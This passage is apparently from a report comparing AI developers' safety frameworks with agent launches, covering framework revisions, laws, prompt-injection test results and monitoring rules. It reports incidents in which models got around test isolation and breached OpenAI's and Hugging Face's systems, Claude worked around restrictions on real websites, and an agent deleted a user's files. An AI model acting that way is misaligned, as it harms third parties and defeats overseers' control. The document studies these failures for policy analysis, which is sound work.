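xAI's framework of 30 June 2026 dropped the MASK limit. xAI (2026) now decides whether the overall risk is acceptable, using risk tiers that it doesn't set out. The new text also mentions red-teaming agents in sandboxes, and says that xAI may run further tests if integrating a model into its systems materially increases the risk. These are more sensible things to examine, but xAI doesn't state any result that would stop a release. xAI published no explanation of this or any earlier revision.

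xAI was also late in updating its framework, taking six months from its February drafts after promising a new version within three (xAI, 2025). In the meantime, on 9 July 2025, it released Grok 4, which could search the web and run code but had no safety report, according to Nolan (2025). The drafts probably didn't cover Grok 4, since they were for models "not currently in development". The table below omits Grok 4 because, like OpenAI's deep research, it changed nothing outside the conversation. The nearest thing to an agent launch was Grok Code Fast 1, a model built for coding agents, which xAI released on 28 August 2025, eight days after its first finished framework.

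### One model under four frameworks

Suppose a model reliably finishes three-hour programming tasks alone, but gets stuck when something unexpected breaks.

Meta would have to give the model the harder tests, because the model has passed the two-hour checkpoint. Microsoft would rate it Medium and could release it under ordinary rules. The model would be far below Amazon's threshold. Under the December 2025 framework, xAI would have looked at how often the model lied, and the three-hour tasks would have made no difference.

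If an update let the model recover from its own errors and work for several days, Microsoft's High level would apply, but Amazon's still would not. Two companies that both have a clause on automated research can therefore have very different obligations for the same agent.

### Agents built on another company's model

Some of the best-known agents come from developers that are not among the twelve with published frameworks in either METR's December 2025 list or Zhu's later collection.

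Manus, then an independent start-up, opened its general-purpose agent to invited users on 6 March 2025. It ran on Anthropic's Claude and fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba isn't among the twelve either. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser to subscribers on its most expensive plan on 9 July 2025. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that first appeared under another name in November 2025, runs on the user's machine with whichever model the user picks.

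The supplier's framework covers part of what can go wrong with these products. When someone asks an agent to renew their car insurance, for example, the supplier has already trained the model and tested whether it can help with weapons, hacking or AI research. The company selling the agent decides how web pages reach the model, whether the agent can use a saved bank card, whether it stops before paying and who sees the logs, while the user provides the accounts.

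Whether a prompt injection succeeds depends partly on how well the supplier trained the model to resist it and partly on whether the product marks web text as untrusted and blocks unexpected emails. The supplier can't test the product's defenses because another company builds them, perhaps months later.

Suppliers try to anticipate this. Microsoft tests its models with tools and multi-agent setups that bring out their abilities, and Meta takes account of the scaffolding available elsewhere. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can also watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but it loses that power once it releases the weights. Microsoft's framework states that companies building on its models will probably need to do further evaluation and mitigation, though it can't make them do so.

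OpenClaw is the most extreme case of this arrangement, because there may be no company between the supplier and the user. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Yue had set the permissions herself, and no supplier's framework would have applied because the loss was far from catastrophic.

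### Does a missing framework count as a lag?

There is a reasonable case that developers who build on other companies' models don't need their own frameworks. Frameworks deal with catastrophic harm, which depends mainly on the model. If Claude can't help build a pathogen, putting it in a browser is unlikely to change that, and a start-up that repeated Anthropic's tests would probably do them worse. Most of the systems in the Agent Index run on models from a few suppliers, so a few good frameworks could cover many products. Counting every reseller as late would also produce a very long list with little bearing on safety.

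The opposing argument is that a supplier's promises bind only the supplier. Perplexity could switch models at any time, and an OpenClaw user can switch mid-task from a model covered by a safety framework to one that isn't. Good scaffolding can also make a model noticeably more capable than it was in the supplier's tests. And if nobody has promised to monitor the finished product, the early date of the supplier's framework doesn't help the customer.

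How much Perplexity's lack of a framework matters depends on what the framework would have contained. If Perplexity had copied another company's in 2025, it would probably have gained a threshold for AI research but no rule about payments. Microsoft's position is similar, since it had a framework within three months of its Copilot Studio preview, but the framework didn't cover the OpenAI models that Copilot Studio used.

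It therefore seems fairest to judge capability thresholds separately from monitoring and permissions. For capability thresholds, the supplier's date counts only if the product runs on that supplier's model. For monitoring and permissions, only the company that controls them can make a commitment, and a company that hasn't made one has lagged. Companies with frameworks did little better on monitoring and permissions.

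### These dates side by side

Where a product runs on another company's model, the table gives the supplier's provision in a separate row.

| Product | Date | Nearest provision | Gap in days | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio autonomous agents, public preview | 19 November 2024 | Microsoft's advanced autonomy levels (8 February 2025) | −81: tracked, in wording only | New levels, which don't reach OpenAI's models |
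| The same, by its supplier's framework | 19 November 2024 | OpenAI's model autonomy levels (18 December 2023) | +337: led | No change before launch; demoted in April 2025 |
| Nova Act, research preview | 31 March 2025 | None that fits a browser agent | Lagged | No change: Amazon has published one version |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | xAI's loss-of-control section (20 August 2025) | +8: tracked | Weakened later: no numerical limit since June 2026 |
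| Muse | 8 September 2026 | Meta's loss-of-control thresholds (7 April 2026) | +154: led | Mixed: new thresholds, but a softer rule for High-risk models |
| Manus, invited users | 6 March 2025 | None of its own | Lagged | None |
| The same, where it runs on Claude | 6 March 2025 | Anthropic's AI R&D threshold (15 October 2024) | +142: led | No change before launch |
| Comet, first subscribers | 9 July 2025 | None of its own | Lagged | None |
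| OpenClaw, first release | November 2025 | None of its own; the supplier depends on the user's choice | Lagged | None |
| All of these products | 2024–2026 | Limits on what a customer's agent may access or do | None: lagged | Meta and xAI promise work against prompt injection, but set no limits on access |

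## Were the revisions responses to products, models, laws or incidents?

The number of days between events shows their order but not their causes. A company that rewrites its framework a week before launching an agent may have done so because of the agent, or the timing may be a coincidence. Developers rarely cite a product as the reason for a revision. A summit deadline explains most of the frameworks published in February 2025, and two new laws led OpenAI and Anthropic to write separate compliance documents. OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 after a worrying test result and a serious security incident.

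### Why close dates prove little

A company that launches eight products a year at even intervals has a launch about every 46 days, so no day is more than 23 days from one. Whenever the company revises its framework, someone can find a launch within 23 days and suggest a connection.

The actual launches bunch together, which leaves some longer gaps, but a revision would still often fall near a launch by chance. If the eight launches fell on random days, a revision on a random day would have about a two-in-three chance of landing within 23 days of at least one.

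Shorter gaps are only somewhat better evidence of a link. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect seven days before the company released computer use. If a company had eight evenly spaced launches a year, about 30% of days would fall within a week of one. Anthropic revised its policy eight times up to July 2026, so we would expect two or three revisions to fall that close to a launch by chance. Google's version 3.0 and its computer use model came fifteen days apart, which is weaker evidence still, because about two-thirds of days would be that close to a launch. The 90-day band used in this comparison would include about four launches around any revision, so "tracked" refers only to timing, not cause.

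The evidence that a product caused a revision would be stronger if the company gave the product as its reason, if a new clause closely fit the product, such as a rule on payments that appears along with a shopping agent, or if the company delayed the launch until the revision was ready. A delay would be the most convincing of these because it costs the company money, while giving a reason does not.

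The reasons developers give for revisions are also biased. Zhu found that their accounts of the revisions failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. If a company loosened a clause so that it could launch an agent, it may well have left that change out of its changelog.

### The reasons companies gave

| Revision | Date | Reason the company gave | Best-supported explanation |
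|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Fixed tests can miss new risks, and early replication abilities did not call for ASL-3 | Experience of testing models |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | None for dropping the autonomy threshold | Unclear; the Paris summit may have set the date |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Models were becoming more capable, and safeguards needed more detail | Expected progress in models |
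| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The main danger at AI R&D-4 was sabotage by AI inside the company, not theft | Rethinking of the threat |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Definitions needed sharpening, and models might come to resist control | Expected progress in models |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | One company cannot solve a collective problem | Competition, and perhaps test results |
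| OpenAI, separate Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | New legal requirements in California and the EU | Law |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The research threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement | Expected progress in models |
| OpenAI, planned rewrite | Announced 18 August 2026 | Astra's test results and the Hugging Face incident | A model result and an incident |
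| xAI, all revisions | 2025–2026 | None | Unknown |

None of these reasons is a product. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions Operator and deep research, but only among the releases whose safety findings the company had already published.

The wording of the clauses doesn't give much support to the idea that products prompted the revisions, either. A revision prompted by a browser agent would presumably mention browsers, payments or passwords, and no framework limits what a customer's agent may access. No company is known to have held back an agent until it had revised its framework.

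Anthropic may still have revised its framework to suit computer use. It removed its automatic trigger for autonomous replication just before the computer use launch, which could have removed an obstacle to the product. But the trigger concerned tasks done in a terminal, and Anthropic gave a plausible reason for changing it. The evidence is too thin to show whether the launch influenced the revision.

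Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was about its rivals, which doesn't fit any of the four explanations well. Model results may have contributed, since Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold.

### The Paris deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February, Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February, and Microsoft and Amazon published theirs on 8 and 9 February. xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened.

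This clustering is much harder to attribute to chance than a revision falling near one of many launches, because five companies acted close to a single date they had known about for months. If each had picked a random day between the two summits, the chance of all five falling in the last eight days would be roughly one in 40 million. That figure overstates the case because it is based only on the companies that clustered, but the deadline is still by far the simplest explanation.

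Google DeepMind is a partial exception. It had already kept the promise by publishing its first framework in May 2024, so it did not have to revise the framework for the summit, though the summit was a convenient occasion to do so.

Companies that already had a framework did not need to publish a new one. On 7 February, OpenAI (2025) reported on its summit commitments and pointed to the framework it had published in December 2023. It released version 2 of that framework 67 days later. Anthropic did not revise its policy in January or February.

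Meta's first framework came out eleven days after Operator launched on 23 January. The framework had no threshold for autonomy, which makes it less likely that Meta wrote it in response to Operator.

The Seoul deadline had much more effect on when companies published their frameworks than on what they wrote about agents. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, but each could choose which risks to cover. Within a week of one another, Microsoft set four levels of autonomy, Amazon set a single threshold for fully automated AI research, and Meta set neither.

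### Two laws and two compliance frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. As Zhu notes, signatories must also maintain a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office each update.

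California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework. If they materially change it, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Such incidents include a model evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

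OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework closely follows both the Code and California's law. Its definition of loss of control combines wording from the two, and it uses California's figure of $1 billion. OpenAI (2026) also gave both sets of rules as its reason for writing the framework. Because the stated reason matches the content, law is the best-supported cause of any agentic provision in this comparison.

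OpenAI had demoted long-range autonomy and replication to Research Categories thirteen months earlier. In the meantime, it launched Codex, ChatGPT agent and Atlas without adding a provision on loss of control. The law was probably a bigger reason for the eventual provision than any of these products.

However, the law doesn't explain everything about the document. OpenAI chose the three capability tiers itself and published them almost five months after the California act took effect. It also keeps the Preparedness Framework separate, and says that the framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds.

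Anthropic also put its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Zhu, its changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, so the first came shortly before the Californian Act took effect. In the framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, which is almost exactly the Act's wording.

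Anthropic has since withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal that hosts the framework, so outsiders can read Anthropic's description of each change but cannot compare it with the originals. Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong thing, because a justification explains why a company revised its framework but not necessarily what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change.

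The laws' influence is also harder to see because both companies put much of their legal compliance in separate documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework themselves contain few signs of either law.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

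OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

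In this case, a model result triggered an existing clause, which is how a framework should work. The result alone did not make a rewrite necessary. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to conclude that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

But the result did show that the framework needed more detail. It had clear rules for recognising a Critical model and much less guidance on how to train, test and sell one. Press accounts dated most of the framework to December 2023, although OpenAI had substantially revised it in April 2025.

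### The Hugging Face incident

In a serious security incident a month before the Astra announcement, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

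According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model mainly responsible for this was a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release. Astra played no part. OpenAI had not been monitoring the research model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

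OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the incident, Astra's results and rapid progress in its internal research. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite.

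Axios also reported that OpenAI said the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The order of events partly supports this. OpenAI stopped some models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems immediately after the incident, before it had the Astra result. It began monitoring all of Astra's tool use only after that result.

For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now also requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools. This rule seems to be more a response to the incident, since it would probably have covered the research model. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

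The incident probably explains the breadth of the planned rewrite better than Astra does. OpenAI already had a rule for a model that reached Critical, but its framework dealt poorly with the danger of the testing itself. But OpenAI announced the rewrite after both events and cited both as reasons, so it is hard to know whether either alone would have been enough.

The training pause is also the closest case in this comparison to a delayed launch. But OpenAI was waiting for better safeguards and more evidence of alignment, and it did not promise to finish the new framework before resuming work or releasing Astra.

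### The rewrite and the products that came first

OpenAI apparently had not published the new framework by early December 2026. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 17 November, 91 days after announcing the rewrite, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which still rated models under the existing categories.

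OpenAI continued to release agents and the models behind them.

- The company published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the rewrite.
- It launched Dots later that month.
- On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as an advance in cybersecurity agents.
- In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol for ChatGPT Work, Codex and its developer platform. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better coding and computer use.

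GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to customers with a High rating for AI self-improvement, so the clause applied for the first time to a model sold for coding. The clause's specific guidelines listed only security controls, but OpenAI also added monitoring and alignment checks, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting the rating but did not expect the extra measures to be enough when it mattered most.

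On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system detected that an agent in training had made limited contact with the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work until two and a half hours had passed. If this alert counted as one of the most serious, OpenAI far exceeded the 30-minute limit it had set for them in August. It then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection.

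During that pause, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the planned release of GPT-6.1.

OpenAI's practices changed faster than its framework. In its November document on managing frontier risk, the company described training its frontier models without an internet connection and using a central control system to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It attributed the stricter requirements to the July incident.

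There is a reasonable case for trying out such rules before writing them into a framework, because a rushed text might fix the wrong safeguards in place, and OpenAI was still discovering weaknesses in September. But until the new version appears, outsiders have to judge each launch against a document that OpenAI itself considers inadequate. There is also some doubt about who is responsible for the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

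### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, other companies disclosed incidents too. Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, Axios reported. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had gained access to another organisation's system because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill at about the same time. An incident can thus affect frameworks indirectly, through a law that follows a year or more later.

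Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

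Anthropic made this substantial change in practice without revising its scaling policy. In November it was still applying version 3.4, from July. A model submitting something improper to a public website falls far below the policy's threshold for catastrophic sabotage. Amodei also denied that any incident had prompted the training delay he announced on 30 November.

### Agents that never launch

The Hugging Face incident arose in internal testing, and the model mainly responsible was never going to be launched, so a comparison of public launches does not include the incident.

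The revisions can also be compared with the date of the incident, which OpenAI began treating as a security incident on 5 July 2026. By then, version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, whose testing rules covered significant agents used only inside the company, was 446 days old. The Frontier Governance Framework had set out tiers for loss of control 38 days before 5 July, and it covers some internal use in which a model gets around oversight. By the measure used for products, the Preparedness Framework's rules led the incident and the Frontier Governance Framework's tiers tracked it, which is an awkward result because the model was unmonitored.

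Part of the explanation is that companies tie many of their safeguards to release or wide internal use, both of which come after testing. Testing also creates some of the danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that frameworks include evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI tested the model's full hacking capabilities by reducing its safeguards and giving it difficult targets, and the isolation around the model then failed.

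Ordinary internal use carries risks too. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused its staff's access to a model trained for long-running tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests before internal deployment had missed. Once a model leaves the isolated research systems, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞. Few customers would give an agent that much access, and developers seldom disclose when their own staff first do so.

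## Were agent risks handled in system cards and product safeguards instead?

No framework limits what a customer's agent may access or do, so every product in the tables above counts as late on that point. The companies could fairly reply that they put those limits in their products instead. OpenAI largely did so for Operator and ChatGPT agent, and published test scores for many of its safeguards. But few other developers published anything comparable, and a company can loosen a product safeguard at any time.

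### The case for leaving it to the product

Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, and an agent that emails the wrong person or obeys an instruction hidden in a web page rarely causes one. Anthropic made this argument when it launched computer use. *Developing a computer use model* explains that operating a computer mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, so the company worried more about "present-day harms rather than future ones". It checked that the new model still needed only ASL-2 safeguards. It also thought introducing computer use then was safer than first adding it to a much more dangerous model.

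Product safeguards can also change much faster than frameworks. After testers found new prompt injections during one session with Operator, OpenAI raised the share of attacks that its monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day.

The best argument for product safeguards is that the same model can be safe in one product and risky in another. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. An attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. The harness of an agent that files expense claims, for instance, might tell the model to flag anything over a hundred dollars. That limit would make no sense for an agent that edits code, so a company-wide framework is a poor place to set such limits.

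Anthropic conceded at launch that computer use might worsen catastrophic risks once models needed ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards, so its argument applied only until then.

### Computer use on launch day

Anthropic offered computer use to developers, who built their own products on it. According to *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic had developed classifiers to detect when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. With American elections approaching, it also monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

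Anthropic left most other precautions to developers and encouraged them to start with low-risk tasks. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted Anthropic's further advice to run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data, let it reach only the websites it needs, and keep a person in the loop.

Anthropic had trained the model to resist prompt injection, but neither launch post gives a success rate for that training or for the classifiers. They do report that Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work on which people usually score 70–75%. While Anthropic was recording its demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage.

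### Operator on launch day

Operator was a consumer product that ran in OpenAI's own browser, so OpenAI could build in the precautions that Anthropic had only recommended. OpenAI considered the risks that the user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a mistake, or the website might be hostile.

To measure mistakes, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 errors, eight of which were easy to undo. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask the user before it completed a purchase, sent an email or did anything else with consequences. Across 607 test tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI estimated that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

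Operator also refused some tasks, such as bank transactions, and did so in 94% of test cases. OpenAI blocked certain websites. On email and similar sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

OpenAI tested prompt injection with 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible to 62% of them, and the final version to 23%. A separate monitor, which paused the agent when it detected a possible attack, caught all but one of 77 attempts. It also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If false alarms occurred independently, a task with 100 harmless screens would have a better than one-in-four chance of being interrupted needlessly. Such interruptions give a company a reason to loosen a safeguard later.

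In March 2025 OpenAI released the same model to selected developers. It kept the checks for prompt injection, but developers could now change the model's basic instructions and run it on their own machines. OpenAI therefore recommended human oversight and isolated environments, much as Anthropic had.

### ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the same confirmations, blocked sites and watch mode, plus two new restrictions. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not trick the agent into revealing stored information about the user. It also restricted the agent's terminal to downloading images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics.

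The card compares ChatGPT agent with both versions of Operator.

| What the model did correctly | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before a consequential action | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Did not leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Did not fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
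| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent always asked for the most serious confirmations, those before completing a financial transaction or changing who could open a document. But it protected data less well than the newer version of Operator, and it failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 2% for that version. The prompt injection scores exclude the monitors and other defences around the model, and most of those tests used attacks from red-teaming. Customers should therefore have seen far fewer leaks than the table suggests.

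Google offered Gemini 2.5 Computer Use to developers, as Anthropic had with computer use, so the companies that build on it decide which accounts it can reach. Staufer and colleagues found dedicated system cards for only a few agents, including Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

### Anthropic's guidance on agents

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, published in August 2025, lists five general principles for building agents: keep people in control, make the agent's behaviour transparent, align it with what people want, protect privacy, and secure its interactions with other systems.

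The document is most specific about Claude Code, which can read files in its working directory without asking but needs approval before it changes code or systems. Users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. For connections to outside services, users can allow access once or permanently, and a company's administrators can choose which services its staff may connect.

This is closer to a rule on permissions than anything in Anthropic's scaling policy, but Anthropic only "aims" to follow the principles. They came at least 158 days after the Claude Code preview and 283 days after computer use, but more than four months before Cowork.

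By April 2026 Anthropic had found that people sometimes stop paying attention to step-by-step approval prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. It responded with Plan Mode, in which Claude Code shows the user its whole plan and waits for approval before starting. The same problem affects how to read OpenAI's scores, because an agent that asks for confirmation 92% of the time offers less protection if the user clicks "yes" without reading.

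Anthropic also acknowledged that its safeguards against prompt injection "are not a guarantee". It pointed out that there was no rigorous standard test for comparing agents' resistance to such attacks, and that nobody independently verified companies' own results. It suggested that standards bodies such as America's NIST maintain shared tests.

### What thirty developers disclosed

If developers had used product safeguards in place of framework rules, their public documents should describe many of those safeguards. The 2025 AI Agent Index is the best available check on whether they do.

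Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, or 1,350 in all. They used only public sources, such as documentation, demonstrations and published papers, and did not test the agents' behaviour. Seven of the researchers filled in the entries, each covering particular topics for all the agents, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The team then gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% had responded by publication, and only four made substantive comments. An online form remains open for later corrections.

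Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with about 8% of entries in the other fields.

The gaps were largest for agents that businesses build and run themselves, with 66% of the safety fields empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products with agent tools. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Manus and an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI each had information in just one.

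Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the paper's case studies lists only two, ChatGPT agent and the Gemini model. For most of the other agents, any published tests covered the underlying model without the tools and permissions that make it an agent.

Documentation of specific safeguards was patchy too. Nine agents had documented sandboxing, seven had documented defences against prompt injection, and nine had no documented guardrails. Four could run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Perplexity's Comet, which works on its own once given a task, had no published safety evaluation or outside testing, although security researchers had found several ways to attack it with prompt injection.

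An empty field does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm an absence. They were sometimes uncertain even about a well-documented product. In the Index's entry for ChatGPT agent, they were "unsure" which existing standards it complies with. Still, a company that relies on this defence needs to show its safeguards to outsiders, and most did not.

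### Did disclosure improve between the two editions?

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) came out in February 2025. It covered 67 systems as of the end of 2024, with 33 fields for each.

| | First edition, 67 systems | 2025 edition, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
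| Safety tests by outsiders | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

Much of the apparent progress in the percentages probably comes from the choice of systems. The first edition included 18 academic projects, while the second favoured widely used products from large companies, which are more likely to have a safety policy. The number of agents with published internal results did not change. The share of developers who answered the researchers' questions fell from 36% to 23%. Staufer and colleagues attribute this drop to the smaller number of academic groups, which had been the most willing to reply.

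The 2025 edition stops at 31 December 2025, so it says nothing about Cowork, Muse or Dots.

### What a product safeguard doesn't oblige a company to do

ChatGPT agent shows the difference between a safeguard that a framework requires and one that a company chooses to add. Its High rating for biology required OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before release, so the company ran a two-stage monitor on all the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out anything about biology, and a reasoning model then judged whether the answer was safe to show. OpenAI also paid researchers to look for jailbreaks and planned to ban dangerous users.

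Prompt injection had no such threshold. OpenAI released the agent with a score of 67% on the hardest data-theft test, and no rule it had published would have blocked the release at 50%. The launch may well have been reasonable given the other defences, but outsiders could not know in advance what score OpenAI would have considered too low.

Product safeguards also don't oblige a company to stop. Watch mode pauses the agent, but no rule requires OpenAI to withdraw an agent that keeps leaking data. OpenAI's framework does require the company to stop for the most dangerous capabilities, as when it paused work on Astra. In September, OpenAI argued that developers should also need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It has proposed nothing similar for what a customer's agent may access.

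Finally, customers may not learn that a safeguard has changed. OpenAI wrote that it "may revisit" watch mode, the terminal restrictions and the decision to disable memory. A system card describes a product at launch, and updating it is voluntary. OpenAI did add a dated note to the Operator card when it released the model to developers, so keeping a public record is feasible. Frameworks are only somewhat better because, as Zhu found, companies' own accounts of their revisions leave out many changes.

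### What if the threshold is wrong?

Companies can reasonably reply that a threshold fixed in advance may turn out to be a bad one. Suppose OpenAI had promised in January 2025 never to release an agent that asked for confirmation less than 92% of the time. ChatGPT agent would have failed with 91.0%, even though it always asked before a financial transaction and OpenAI believed that flaws in the test made the score too low. The original Operator, which scored 92% in January, would also have failed with its 90.8% in the July comparison, presumably because OpenAI had changed the test.

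Capability thresholds have the same problem. Anthropic decided that its first trigger for autonomous replication was too low, and OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

This is a strong argument against fixing a percentage years ahead, but a weaker one against the other two obligations. A company can announce when it loosens a safeguard, or say what kind of failure would make it withdraw a product, without setting a percentage in advance. It could also promise to run the same few tests at every launch and explain any score that got worse, as the score for refusing financial tasks did.

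### How much of the lag remains

If launch-day safeguards count as provisions, Operator and ChatGPT agent move from "lagged" to "tracked" on limits to access and action, with a gap of zero days. Computer use moves only partway, because Anthropic left most of the limits to developers. Safeguards released with a product cannot count as leading it, so they cannot show that a company prepared for agents in advance.

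The developers of Comet, Manus, and many of the other agents in the Index have published too little to change the conclusion.

The defence is also weak for autonomy and loss of control. Confirmations limit what an agent can do without approval, but they do not show whether it would deceive its overseers or evade a monitor. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a review of the launch, criticised OpenAI for saying nothing about misalignment and apparently not measuring autonomy, which the reviewer took to be the main capability behind OpenAI's misalignment safeguards. The defence therefore does not change ChatGPT agent's gap of −315 days on that risk.

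## How have outside trackers judged the frameworks on agents?

Outside trackers have found the frameworks weak on the risks that matter most for agents. In the most detailed study, the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. In a later assessment, reviewers gave no company better than a D+ for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The trackers disagree much more about which company is ahead and whether particular revisions made the frameworks better or worse.

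### Which frameworks mention autonomy

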